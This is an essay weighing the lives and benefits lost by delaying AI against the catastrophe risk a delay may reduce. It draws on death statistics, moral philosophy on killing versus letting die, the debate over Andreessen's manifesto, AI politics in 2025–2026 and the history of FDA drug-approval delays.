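# The cost of delaying AI: lives and benefits forgone

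## What it means to say that delay costs lives

Governments, companies and scientists disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance. Some fear accidents, misuse or, at the extreme, a loss of human control over systems more capable than people, and they ask for time to prepare. Others answer that if AI will help to find cures, make societies richer or protect them from pandemics, then waiting leaves some people without help that would otherwise have reached them. Economists call the benefit someone gives up by choosing one course over another an opportunity cost, and the opportunity cost of delaying AI may include lives.

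A slowdown is any measure that delays advances in AI capabilities. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The largest hopes and fears concern the systems that might follow them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match humans across intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed humans in almost all of those tasks.

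### Three strengths of the claim

In its weak form, the claim is that some people will die who would have lived had AI arrived sooner. Almost anyone who expects AI to do some good in medicine must accept this, but accepting it doesn't commit them to going fast. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects great medical gains and still publicly called for a slower pace in September 2026.

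The middle form adds that the loss is large enough to count against caution. Supporting this claim requires comparing the deaths from waiting with the harm that waiting avoids. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a bold version of the case, likening superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

The strong form of the claim is that delaying AI amounts to killing, a position the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took in a 2023 manifesto. Unlike the other forms, it requires the moral premise that someone who holds back a rescue bears the same kind of responsibility as someone who kills. No count of deaths can establish that premise, so the strong form could be false even if the figure of sixty million lives were exactly right.

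### Kinds of slowdown

How much a slowdown costs depends on what, exactly, stops.

If a developer pauses a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, the public can still use existing models but goes without the next improvement. Chip makers and researchers keep working during the pause, so training may move faster than before once it resumes. Bostrom lists this rebound among the dangers of a pause, because a sudden jump is riskier than steady progress. The rebound would also make up some of the lost time, which would reduce the lives and benefits lost to the delay.

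A delayed release is different, because the model already exists. Customers wait, but the company can keep using the model in its own research. Safety researchers can also study the real system, which is why Bostrom prefers a short wait at this stage to slower development before it.

How long a regulation delays AI depends heavily on its design, and two laws that look almost identical on paper could cause very different delays. Suppose a law requires four months of outside testing before each launch. If the developer can build its next model while testers examine the current one, every launch comes four months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer needs approval before starting the next model, each generation adds another four months, and after six generations the public is two years behind.

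An indefinite ban has no end date, so there is no length of delay to use in a calculation. Anyone who would die while it lasts loses the whole benefit. Supporters of such a ban do not necessarily want it to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

These kinds can also turn into one another. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, and even a small chance of that can add a lot to the expected delay. A hypothetical one-year pause with a 5% chance of lasting thirty years instead has an expected length of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or about two and a half years.

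### The calculation

The cost in lives is a product of three numbers:

**lives lost = deaths per year from a cause × share of them that AI would prevent × years by which the benefit really slips**

A year's slowdown in AI development need not postpone a cure by a year. Pass-through is the share of the slowdown that becomes delay in the benefit. If a one-year pause delays a treatment by three months, pass-through is 0.25. The lives lost to delay are statistical lives, meaning deaths we can expect in a population without knowing who will die.

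The largest estimate uses the highest plausible value for every term. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a technology ended all death and a one-year slowdown delayed it by a full year, the estimate would be 62 million × 1 × 1, or 62 million lives.

This is an upper limit, and even optimistic estimates are somewhat lower. In his own model, Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch people would have the same chance of dying in a given year as a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400. Among 8 billion people, that would still mean nearly 6 million deaths a year, so the share of deaths prevented would be closer to 90% than 100%.

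Delay also avoids some harm, which has to be weighed against the lives lost. Some of it may be ordinary harm, such as fraud or accidents, but only a lower probability of catastrophe, the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone, can offset a number like 62 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered this probability by about three quarters of a percentage point would save as many lives, on average, as would be lost under the largest estimate. A delay that lowered it by less would lose lives on balance.

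### Why a year's delay costs a year of the full benefit

Delaying a treatment by one year loses a full year of its benefit at full adoption, even though no treatment reaches everyone on its first day. Plotting the benefit over time with and without the delay shows why.

Suppose a new drug goes from preventing no deaths to preventing 1 million a year, climbing steadily over ten years, and then stays at that level. On a graph of deaths prevented per year, a one-year delay moves the whole curve one year to the right, and the lives lost are the area between the original curve and the delayed one. The gap is 50,000 lives in the first year, 100,000 in each of the next nine, and 50,000 in the eleventh, when the delayed curve reaches the top. The total is 1 million, equal to one full year at the drug's final level, although no single year's loss exceeds 100,000.

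The total loss from a delay does not depend on how the benefits climb to their final level. Suppose *f(t)*, the number of deaths prevented per year at time *t*, starts at zero and settles at *B*. If a delay shifts this whole curve later by *d* years, the gap between *f(t)* and *f(t − d)*, added up over all years, is *B × d*. A slow rollout therefore does not by itself reduce the total loss, but spreads it over later years, when people are less likely to notice it.

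Fewer lives are lost to delay if the drug catches up. Suppose it starts a year late but its use grows faster, so that it still reaches full use in year ten. The loss then falls to 500,000 lives, a pass-through of 0.5. If it catches up with the original schedule by year five, the loss is 250,000, a pass-through of 0.25. This could happen if trial sites and factories used the extra year to prepare, or if a better model did the research more quickly once it arrived. But pass-through could also exceed 1. If a pause scattered research teams or frightened off investors, the benefit could be delayed by more than the length of the pause.

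The rule also assumes that the benefit lasts and would not have come by another route. If ordinary research would have put an equally good drug into full use by year five, the curves merge there and the one-year delay costs 450,000 lives. The comparison is always with what would have happened without the slowdown (the counterfactual), including progress that does not depend on frontier AI.

### What people die of

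The remaining terms, deaths per year and the share that AI would prevent, vary enormously by cause. *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet, gives 61 million deaths for 2023. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025) estimate 60.0 million for the same year, with a range of 59.0 to 61.2 million, in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. Both totals are slightly below Bostrom's rounded figure.

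The total number of deaths is more certain than the breakdown by cause. According to WHO, countries reported a cause for only about a third of the 61 million deaths, so many of the other causes come from statistical models.

The table below uses estimates from Naghavi and colleagues. The age-standardised death rate holds the population's mix of ages constant, so its trend excludes the effect of ageing populations. The last column gives the average years of life lost per death, measured against a reference lifespan.

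| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Change in age-standardised death rate, 2000–2023 | Years of life lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.01 | −64.4% | 37 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases (all ages) | 1.11 | −67.2% | 45 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.83 | −59.9% | 49 |
| Malaria | 0.67 | −34.5% | 73 |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 19.2 | −33.2% | 21 |
| Cancers | 10.6 | −18.8% | 25 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.2 | +3.7% (could be zero) | 12 |
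| All causes | 60.0 | −30.5% | 30 |

Tuberculosis, diarrhoea, HIV and malaria together killed about 3.6 million people, or 6% of the total. Doctors already know how to prevent most of these deaths with antibiotics, rehydration salts, clean water, antiviral drugs and bed nets. About nine in ten tuberculosis deaths came from strains that standard drugs can treat. The wider group of infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional causes accounts for 10.3 million deaths, many of which existing means could also prevent. These causes affect the young most. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports from the same study that 4.67 million children died before the age of five.

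For malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, the main shortages are of money and delivery. CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, puts deaths from the three diseases at 2.47 million in 2024 and describes how cuts in aid from the United States and other wealthy countries have disrupted medical services. A new drug does little for patients who cannot get the existing one. AI might still help, with cheaper diagnosis or a vaccine that spares people repeated clinic visits, but anyone who attributes these deaths to slowing AI has to explain how AI would overcome these shortages.

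Death counts understate the harm done by diseases that kill young people. Dementia kills more than three times as many people as malaria, but malaria takes 49 million years of life each year, compared with 28 million for dementia, because malaria kills mostly small children.

Medicine can already prevent some deaths from heart disease, stroke and cancer, but not others. In high-income countries, according to WHO, deaths from ischaemic heart disease (blocked arteries to the heart) fell by 18% between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke fell by 26%, even though the populations were ageing. In lower-middle-income countries, both roughly doubled. Blood-pressure drugs, statins and less smoking could therefore prevent a good part of the 19.2 million cardiovascular deaths. Among cancers, the age-standardised death rate from stomach cancer has dropped by 47% since 2000, while the rate for pancreatic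 cancer, which killed about 550,000 people in 2023, has barely changed.

The case that patients are waiting for new knowledge is much stronger for Alzheimer's disease, since the death rate is about the same as it was twenty-three years ago. Suppose AI led to a treatment that prevented half of all dementia deaths, and a one-year slowdown delayed it by six months. With 2.2 million dementia deaths a year, the delay would lead to 2.2 million × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 550,000, additional deaths. Naghavi and colleagues' range for dementia deaths is very wide, from 0.5 to 5.4 million, so the result could be anywhere from 140,000 to 1.3 million, even without counting the uncertainty in the two guesses about the treatment's effect and the length of the delay. The top of that range is still only about a fiftieth of 62 million.

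Ageing is not listed in the table because statisticians record the disease that ends an old person's life. Its effect shows up in total deaths, which rose from 50.7 million in 2000 to 60.0 million in 2023 even though the age-standardised rate fell by almost a third. The increase therefore comes from a larger and older population. Chronic diseases killed 44.8 million people in 2023. The United Nations' *Ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages* reports that they killed 18 million people under 70 in 2021, which suggests that roughly three in five of their victims were 70 or older. Someone saved from a stroke at 85 often dies of something else a few years later. Curing diseases one at a time therefore falls well short of the largest version of the claim, and the 62 million figure assumes a treatment for ageing itself.

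## The accusation that slowing AI is killing

Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. He spends most of its roughly 5,000 words defending technology, economic growth and free markets. In the passage on AI, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces, he writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could do together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

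According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He gives no figures. His examples include car crashes and friendly fire, which differ a lot in death toll and in the technology needed to prevent them. Car crashes kill far more people, and the software that might prevent them is narrower than the frontier models that most slowdown proposals target.

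### Reception

The Axios columnist thought the lines about saving lives would have made a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there. But Andreessen went on to list "bad ideas" that he considers enemies, among them "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The columnist pointed out that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics, and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety.

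In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine. 404 Media likewise accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman.

Critics also pointed to Andreessen's wealth. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* put his fortune at around $1.8 billion and noted that early investors in AI stand to gain the most from it. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

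The writer James Pethokoukis agreed with Andreessen, telling him that the line about preventable deaths was "an obvious truth" in an interview titled *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. NonZero Newsletter, which is hostile to Andreessen, described his essays as motivational texts for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Other optimists left the accusation out. Fortune (2023) compared Andreessen with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who agreed that safety worries shouldn't hold up new technology but struck a milder tone. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reposted his 2023 conversation with Horowitz, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

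### The argument in steps

Andreessen asserts the accusation without much argument. To reach his conclusion, he needs something like the following:

1. Faster AI would prevent some deaths.
2. A slowdown delays that help, so some people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. The people who impose the slowdown can foresee those deaths.
4. Someone who knowingly stops help from reaching a dying person is as guilty as someone who kills.
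5. Nothing excuses the slowdown, such as a larger number of lives that it saves.

Therefore, slowing AI is a form of killing.

A slowdown would plausibly lead to some deaths. The claim about foresight is weaker, because many supporters of a slowdown believe it would save lives on balance. They may be wrong, but a mistake made while trying to save lives isn't murder. Murder also normally requires an intention to kill, or something close to it. A regulator who requires four months of safety tests intends the tests, and would be glad if nobody died in the meantime.

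When Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend the line, he said that the deaths from holding back AI are as "severe and important" as deaths by shooting. This is easier to accept than what he wrote in the manifesto. A woman who dies of cancer at forty loses as much as one who is shot at forty, so a government should care equally about preventing both deaths. But how bad a death is doesn't settle how guilty anyone is of it, since people who die in earthquakes lose just as much and nobody has murdered them.

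### Blocking a rescue

There is a good case, though, for a version of the claim that stopping help is as bad as killing.

A swimmer is drowning off a beach. One man on the sand could swim out to her but doesn't. Another sees a lifeguard running towards the water and holds the lifeguard back. Both men behave badly, but the second behaves much worse, although he never touches the swimmer. She would have lived if he had stayed at home, whereas the first man's absence would have changed nothing. The second man also only had to leave the lifeguard alone, which is far less to ask of someone than risking his life in the sea.

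On this reading, AI developers are the lifeguard, and a government that slows them down is the man holding her arm. The comparison explains why some people find the accusation obviously right. It is also a better argument than the claim that everyone who fails to prevent a death has killed.

Philippa Foot thought the difference between killing and letting die lies in a person's relation to the chain of events that ends in death. A killer starts the chain or keeps it going. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* adds two more of her categories, enabling a harm and forbearing to prevent it. People who slow AI don't give anyone cancer, so they neither start the chain nor sustain it. But they do more than stand by if they stop others from helping.

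McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes a test for cases that fall between killing and letting die. Withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was already working, complete and able to continue by itself, and letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed further effort from the person who withdraws it. In one of McMahan's examples, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that someone else has set up. A third person knowingly takes the net away, and the man dies. McMahan counts this as killing, although the fire drove the man to jump.

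The result of this test depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose hospitals already use an AI system that detects blood poisoning hours before doctors do, and a government orders them to switch it off for no good reason. Patients whom the system would have saved then die, so the order is close to removing the net.

If a government holds up the release of a better model that a company has already trained, the net exists but nobody has put it under the window yet. If the government instead slows the training of a future model, there is no net, and nobody knows whether the company can make one that will hold. Most proposals for a slowdown concern future models, so they are far from McMahan's clear cases of killing.

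The strength of the accusation also depends on who does the slowing. A developer that pauses its own training withdraws aid that it would still have to work to provide, which is at most letting die under McMahan's test. A government that stops an unwilling developer interferes with someone else's effort, and the comparison with the lifeguard is strongest in this case. Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down together falls somewhere between the two, since firms that agreed to a common limit would restrain each other as well as themselves.

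### When the rescuer endangers other people

Two stories by Foot show why blocking a rescue can be the right thing to do. In the first, rescuers are hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. They hear of another person in danger elsewhere and drive on, leaving him to die. Foot thinks this is permissible. In the second, the one person is trapped on the narrow road to the beach, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks they may not do this, although in both stories driving on saves five people and leaves one dead.

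Suppose someone stands in front of the jeep in the second story and refuses to move, and the five people drown. This person has knowingly stopped a rescue, and four more people have died than if the jeep had continued. But the blocker has not murdered anybody, because the rescuers had no right to drive on. So a person who blocks a rescue is not always as guilty as a killer. To judge the blocker, we first have to know what the rescuers were about to do to everyone else.

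Those who want to slow AI believe that building it quickly could also kill people. If launching superintelligence might kill everyone, its developers are putting eight billion people in danger, few of whom have agreed to it. Andreessen leaves out this risk. Leaving it out is fair for AI that reads X-rays, but not for a frontier model that even its developers fear they might lose control of.

The first of two good replies is that Foot's rescuers are certain to kill the man on the road, whereas AI only creates a risk, and we let rescuers impose risks all the time. Ambulances run red lights and occasionally hit someone. Whether the risk from AI is acceptable then depends on the probability of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake. If the probability were one in a million, a launch would kill 8,000 people on average, and delaying a cure for cancer to avoid that would be hard to justify.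 At 1%, the launch would kill 80 million people on average, more than die of all causes in a year. People who disagree about whether slowing AI is murderous mostly disagree about this probability and how much a delay would lower it.

The second reply is that the people AI could endanger overlap with the people it could save. A patient with a fatal illness might accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, and Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery relies on this. But a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first, and an AI launch would also expose a healthy twenty-year-old to the same risk as the dying patient, with much less to gain from haste.

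A defender of speed might instead cite another of Foot's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think turning it is permissible. Perhaps AI developers are likewise steering humanity away from disease and towards a smaller danger. But the trolley is already moving, while the danger from a new AI system starts with the people who build it, which makes them more like the jeep's driver.

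### Uncertain help and ordinary spending

The lifeguard can see the swimmer and has a good chance of reaching her, whereas slowing AI affects patients nobody can identify, through treatments nobody has discovered. Do these differences weaken the duty to let the rescue go ahead?

The accusation of killing weakens in proportion to the uncertainty about whether slowing AI would cause deaths. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of delaying by a year a drug that would save 100,000 people annually. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, and a government that ignored it would be careless. But carelessness with a 10% chance of harm isn't murder. We blame a reckless driver for the risk he creates, but much less than someone who aims his car at a pedestrian. If a possible cure counts in proportion to its probability, so does a possible catastrophe, and Andreessen can't consistently count the first while putting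 "existential risk" on a list of enemies.

The argument may also prove too much, because almost any use of money leaves someone to die whom the money could have saved. If rich donors can save a life for $5,000, then by this reasoning an investor who puts $10 million into a software company has left 2,000 people to die. Econlib distinguishes shooting a child, which is murder, from failing to give the $100 that would save his life, which is no crime. (Real charities need much more than $100 to save a life.) Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) point out in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that if there were no such distinction, there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children in poor countries.

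Someone who relies on the lifeguard comparison can answer this objection by saying that investors who keep their money only fail to rescue people, while regulators who slow AI block a rescue, so only the regulators are guilty. But many ordinary laws also block rescues. A patent stops rival factories from making cheap copies of a drug, and some patients die because they can't afford the original. Few people think patent holders are murderers, since the profits from one drug help pay for the next. We judge patents by their overall effects, and it's hard to see why AI safety rules should face a harsher test.

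McMahan himself doubted how much the difference between killing and letting die matters. Suppose you must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. McMahan found it hard to believe that how you act in that one case could matter more than a whole human life. Readers who share his doubt may sympathize somewhat with Andreessen, since deaths from delay would then count as heavily as killings.

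Calling a slowdown "murder" would add little to the case against it, however. If killing is no worse than letting die, deaths from a slowdown count fully, but so do deaths from AI accidents and deaths that a donation would have prevented, and only the totals matter. If killing is worse, most slowdowns still count as letting die, because they hold back help that doesn't exist yet. Either way, the case against a slowdown has to rest on how many people it would save and how many would die because of it.

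### The claim in politics, 2025–2026

Politicians who oppose slowing AI have rarely argued that delay would cause deaths. In February 2025 JD Vance, the US vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He spoke mainly about growth and secondarily about authoritarian rivals, and mentioned health care only in passing. Vance had been a venture capitalist before entering politics, and Andreessen was among the backers of the fund he co-founded.

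David Sacks, whom Donald Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has mostly argued that the United States is in a race with China and must win it. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Sacks is also a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups.

Pressure for a slower pace then came from inside the AI companies. In July 2026 more than a thousand of their employees signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, not to impose an immediate pause. They argued on safety grounds, but they also had interests on both sides. Many of them would earn more if AI advanced quickly, while limits agreed among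 the leading firms could keep newcomers out. A Financial Times column, which appeared in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, raises the suspicion that industry leaders want a "cosy cartel" but still supports a slowdown.

By September the industry had split over Anthropic's proposal to limit the pace of AI development. Financial Express' *AI slowdown a 'Double-edged Sword' for IT majors* reported that leaders at OpenAI, Google and the developer of Grok supported it, while Meta, the American and Chinese governments, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that faster development requires, seemingly did not.

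Trump was blunter than his officials. He promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He also stressed competition with China, the Financial Times columnist noted, so his argument, too, is about rivalry. His record is more mixed. The Washington Free Beacon reports that over the summer he moved from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of some models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Technology investors, including Andreessen, had supported his 2024 campaign.

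Opinion writers who oppose a pause follow a similar pattern. The Free Beacon's article, for example, argues from rivalry and security. It criticizes a proposal to model an AI treaty on the one that limits nuclear weapons, pointing out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since that treaty took effect, though four in more than half a century could equally count as a success. It also attacks a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building new AI computing capacity in the United States. The outlet is conservative and both politicians are on the left, so it has a political interest in the dispute.

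Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the large IT services company Cognizant, bases his case on human control of AI in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). According to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), he thinks that a slower frontier won't make anyone safer and that companies should use networks of specialised AI agents under firm human supervision. Cognizant helps clients install such systems, and in an earlier interview, *Cognizant’s CEO on staying ahead of the tech jobs ‘tsunami’* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025), Kumar said he expected AI to open up the biggest market the company had ever had.

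Economic growth can also be a reason to slow AI down. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. If companies haven't absorbed the AI they already have, a pause in new models would do them little harm. This may be true of office work for a year or two, but it applies less to medicine, where a discovery might depend on a model that doesn't exist yet.

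Accusing the American government of killing people by delaying AI assumes that it can hold the technology back, which fits badly with the arguments from rivalry. The Heritage Foundation's *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* maintains that nobody can stop AI development because the economic and military incentives are too strong. If that is true, an American slowdown wouldn't deprive patients of a cure for long, since a company in China or elsewhere would develop it. The United States might lose its lead, but little of the delay would reach the world's patients, and few would die because of it.

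## Unseen victims and imagined disasters

In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen accuses people who slow AI of a form of murder, but he doesn't explain why decent officials would let patients die. Critics of drug regulation argue that officials are too cautious because nobody can see who dies as a result of their caution.

### Bastiat's window and Schelling's miner

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the classic illustration of this idea in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850). A shopkeeper pays a glazier six francs to replace a broken window. People see the glazier's income but not the shoes or the book that the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought, so they wrongly conclude that broken windows are good for trade.

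Bastiat thought a bad economist considers only the visible effect of a law, while a good one also considers the effects that people have to foresee. If AI is slowed, the visible effect might be a safety test that catches a dangerous flaw, and the unseen effect might be a cure that comes late. But Bastiat also warned that when the first effects of a measure are pleasant, the later ones are usually disastrous. A government that speeds up AI because the early products are useful could be making the mistake he described.

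In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. But if the same people heard that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die, hardly anyone would give money.

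Econlib recounts another of Schelling's contrasts, in which a community will spend millions to save a trapped miner yet refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling didn't consider this irrational, since abandoning a known person in distress is different from accepting a small risk that everyone shares. Still, a person who dies for lack of a guardrail is just as real, and it is hard to see why her life should matter less because we learn her name later.

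### The regulator's two mistakes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. It can err by approving a harmful drug or by needlessly delaying patients' access to a good one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* describes two ways an imaginary boy called Tommy might die. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents, and people blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never find out that the drug existed.

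Former FDA officials have described the resulting pressure. Alexander Schmidt, who once ran the agency, said he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating it for failing to approve a drug, whereas hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, quotes his remark. Henry Miller led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

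The economist Alex Tabarrok, another long-standing critic of the agency, writes in *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the victims of needless delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". He adds that doctors tend to correct wrongful approvals, because they keep watching an approved drug, notice the injuries and stop using it. A drug that never reaches the market produces no such evidence, so almost nobody checks whether the refusal was a mistake.

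The FDA's caution stems partly from thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies. In the United States, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and she later received a presidential medal. Americans could see what her caution had spared them only because other countries had sold the drug. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and by 1967 the average review time had risen from seven months to thirty.

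### How many people died waiting for beta blockers?

The best-known estimate of deaths from needless delay concerns the use of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, after a heart attack. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. A study published seven months earlier had shown that it worked, and the agency estimated it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year.

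*The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) gives two estimates of the deaths from waiting for beta blockers, both based on the same number of lives saved per year. A delay of seven months gives about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But there was clinical evidence as early as 1974 that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks, and counting from then gives a delay of seven years and 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, about twelve times as many. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, assumes 17,000 lives a year and estimates as many as 100,000 deaths.

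The high estimates rely on hindsight. Many treatments look promising in early studies and later disappoint, but a critic looking back from 1981 can pick out one that succeeded. To judge the FDA's demand for stronger evidence, we'd also have to count the patients it protected from drugs that looked just as promising in 1974 and proved useless or harmful.

The FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, explained that the agency had demanded long animal studies of beta blockers because some were suspected of causing tumours and many patients would take them for years. William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, replied that one of them, practolol, could have been saving 10,000 American lives a year, and that its side effects were trivial in comparison. Gieringer lists about 1,000 practolol casualties in Britain, but if Wardell was right about the benefit, waiting did much more harm.

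Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on sale in the United States since 1968. Doctors were free to prescribe it after heart attacks, although the FDA hadn't approved that use. Gieringer concedes this in a footnote but answers that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes. Some patients must still have received it, and they shouldn't be counted as victims of the delay.

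The estimates also assume that earlier approval would have brought forward the whole benefit, a pass-through of 1. But Gieringer himself notes that doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than ten years after the first approvals, so approving those drugs a year earlier might have changed little. He suspects that the FDA's limits on advertising slowed their use further.

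Even so, the lowest estimate is thousands of deaths during a review the agency described as fast. The case is good evidence that a regulator can cause many deaths that hardly anyone notices.

The right amount of caution depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so regulators should not always be less strict. Tabarrok reports work by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept for each disease. The usual limit is 2.5%. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills almost everyone who has it, they found that the best limit was 27.9%, because these patients have little to lose by trying a drug that doesn't work. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the usual limit.

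### Do people neglect victims they can't identify?

Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested Schelling's idea in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, which examined whether people give more to a victim who has already been picked out, even if they learn nothing about that victim. They gave 76 students $10 each, and half of the students then lost it in a draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost, identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

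In a second experiment, 234 people around Pittsburgh earned $5 for filling in a survey and could donate any of it towards a house for a poor family. Everyone read the same descriptions of four families. People told by letter that the charity had already chosen one of the families gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 among those told it had yet to choose. In the first group 70% gave something, compared with 57% in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, the second only just.

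Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that thinking carefully made people less sympathetic to an identified victim without making them more sympathetic to statistical ones. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated that research with changes and found no preference for identified victims. According to the page on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online atlas of replications, whether the victim was identified or statistical explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, and at most 0.3% allowing for chance.

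In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped. Identification therefore accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was most reliable for a single victim, such as a photographed child living in poverty. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the collection and saw signs that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the correlation was 0.002.

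In another study, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight who would die unless donors raised $500,000 for a new drug. Some participants saw the children's names and pictures, and others did not. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a detectable difference to the amount.

None of this later work repeats the 2003 design exactly, so a small effect of that kind may still exist. But the criticism of the FDA doesn't depend on it. Officials would still avoid wrongful approvals even if the public felt equally sorry for every victim, because journalists and politicians can trace an injury to a decision.

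Research on how people judge risk also supports the suspicion that they worry too much about an AI disaster. In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards. Those that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once, such as nuclear power, scored high on what Slovic called dread. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it, while experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths more closely. An AI catastrophe would score high on dread, while heart disease, which kills millions every year, wouldn't.

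People also seem to respond to the share of a group that dies. Small and Loewenstein describe earlier research that found strong support for only this explanation of the preference for identified victims. People are more horrified when all 100 members of a group die than when 100 people die across a country. By this pattern, 62 million deaths a year among 8 billion people would trouble us far less per death than extinction would.

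Dread doesn't show that a fear is mistaken. People dread nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions, and Slovic thought that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error. Dread is a reason to check estimates of the probability of catastrophe carefully, because it may lead people to accept high ones too readily.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

The story about Tommy contrasts a visible child who dies of a wrongful approval with an invisible one who dies of delay, but with AI the victims on both sides are invisible. Nobody has died in an AI catastrophe of the kind that worries supporters of a slowdown, and if a pause prevented one, nobody would know whom it had saved. Future generations are even harder to see than patients, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent them from being born. Ethicists disagree about whether that counts as a loss to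 them, but a critic who complains that we ignore unseen victims must give a reason for leaving future generations out.

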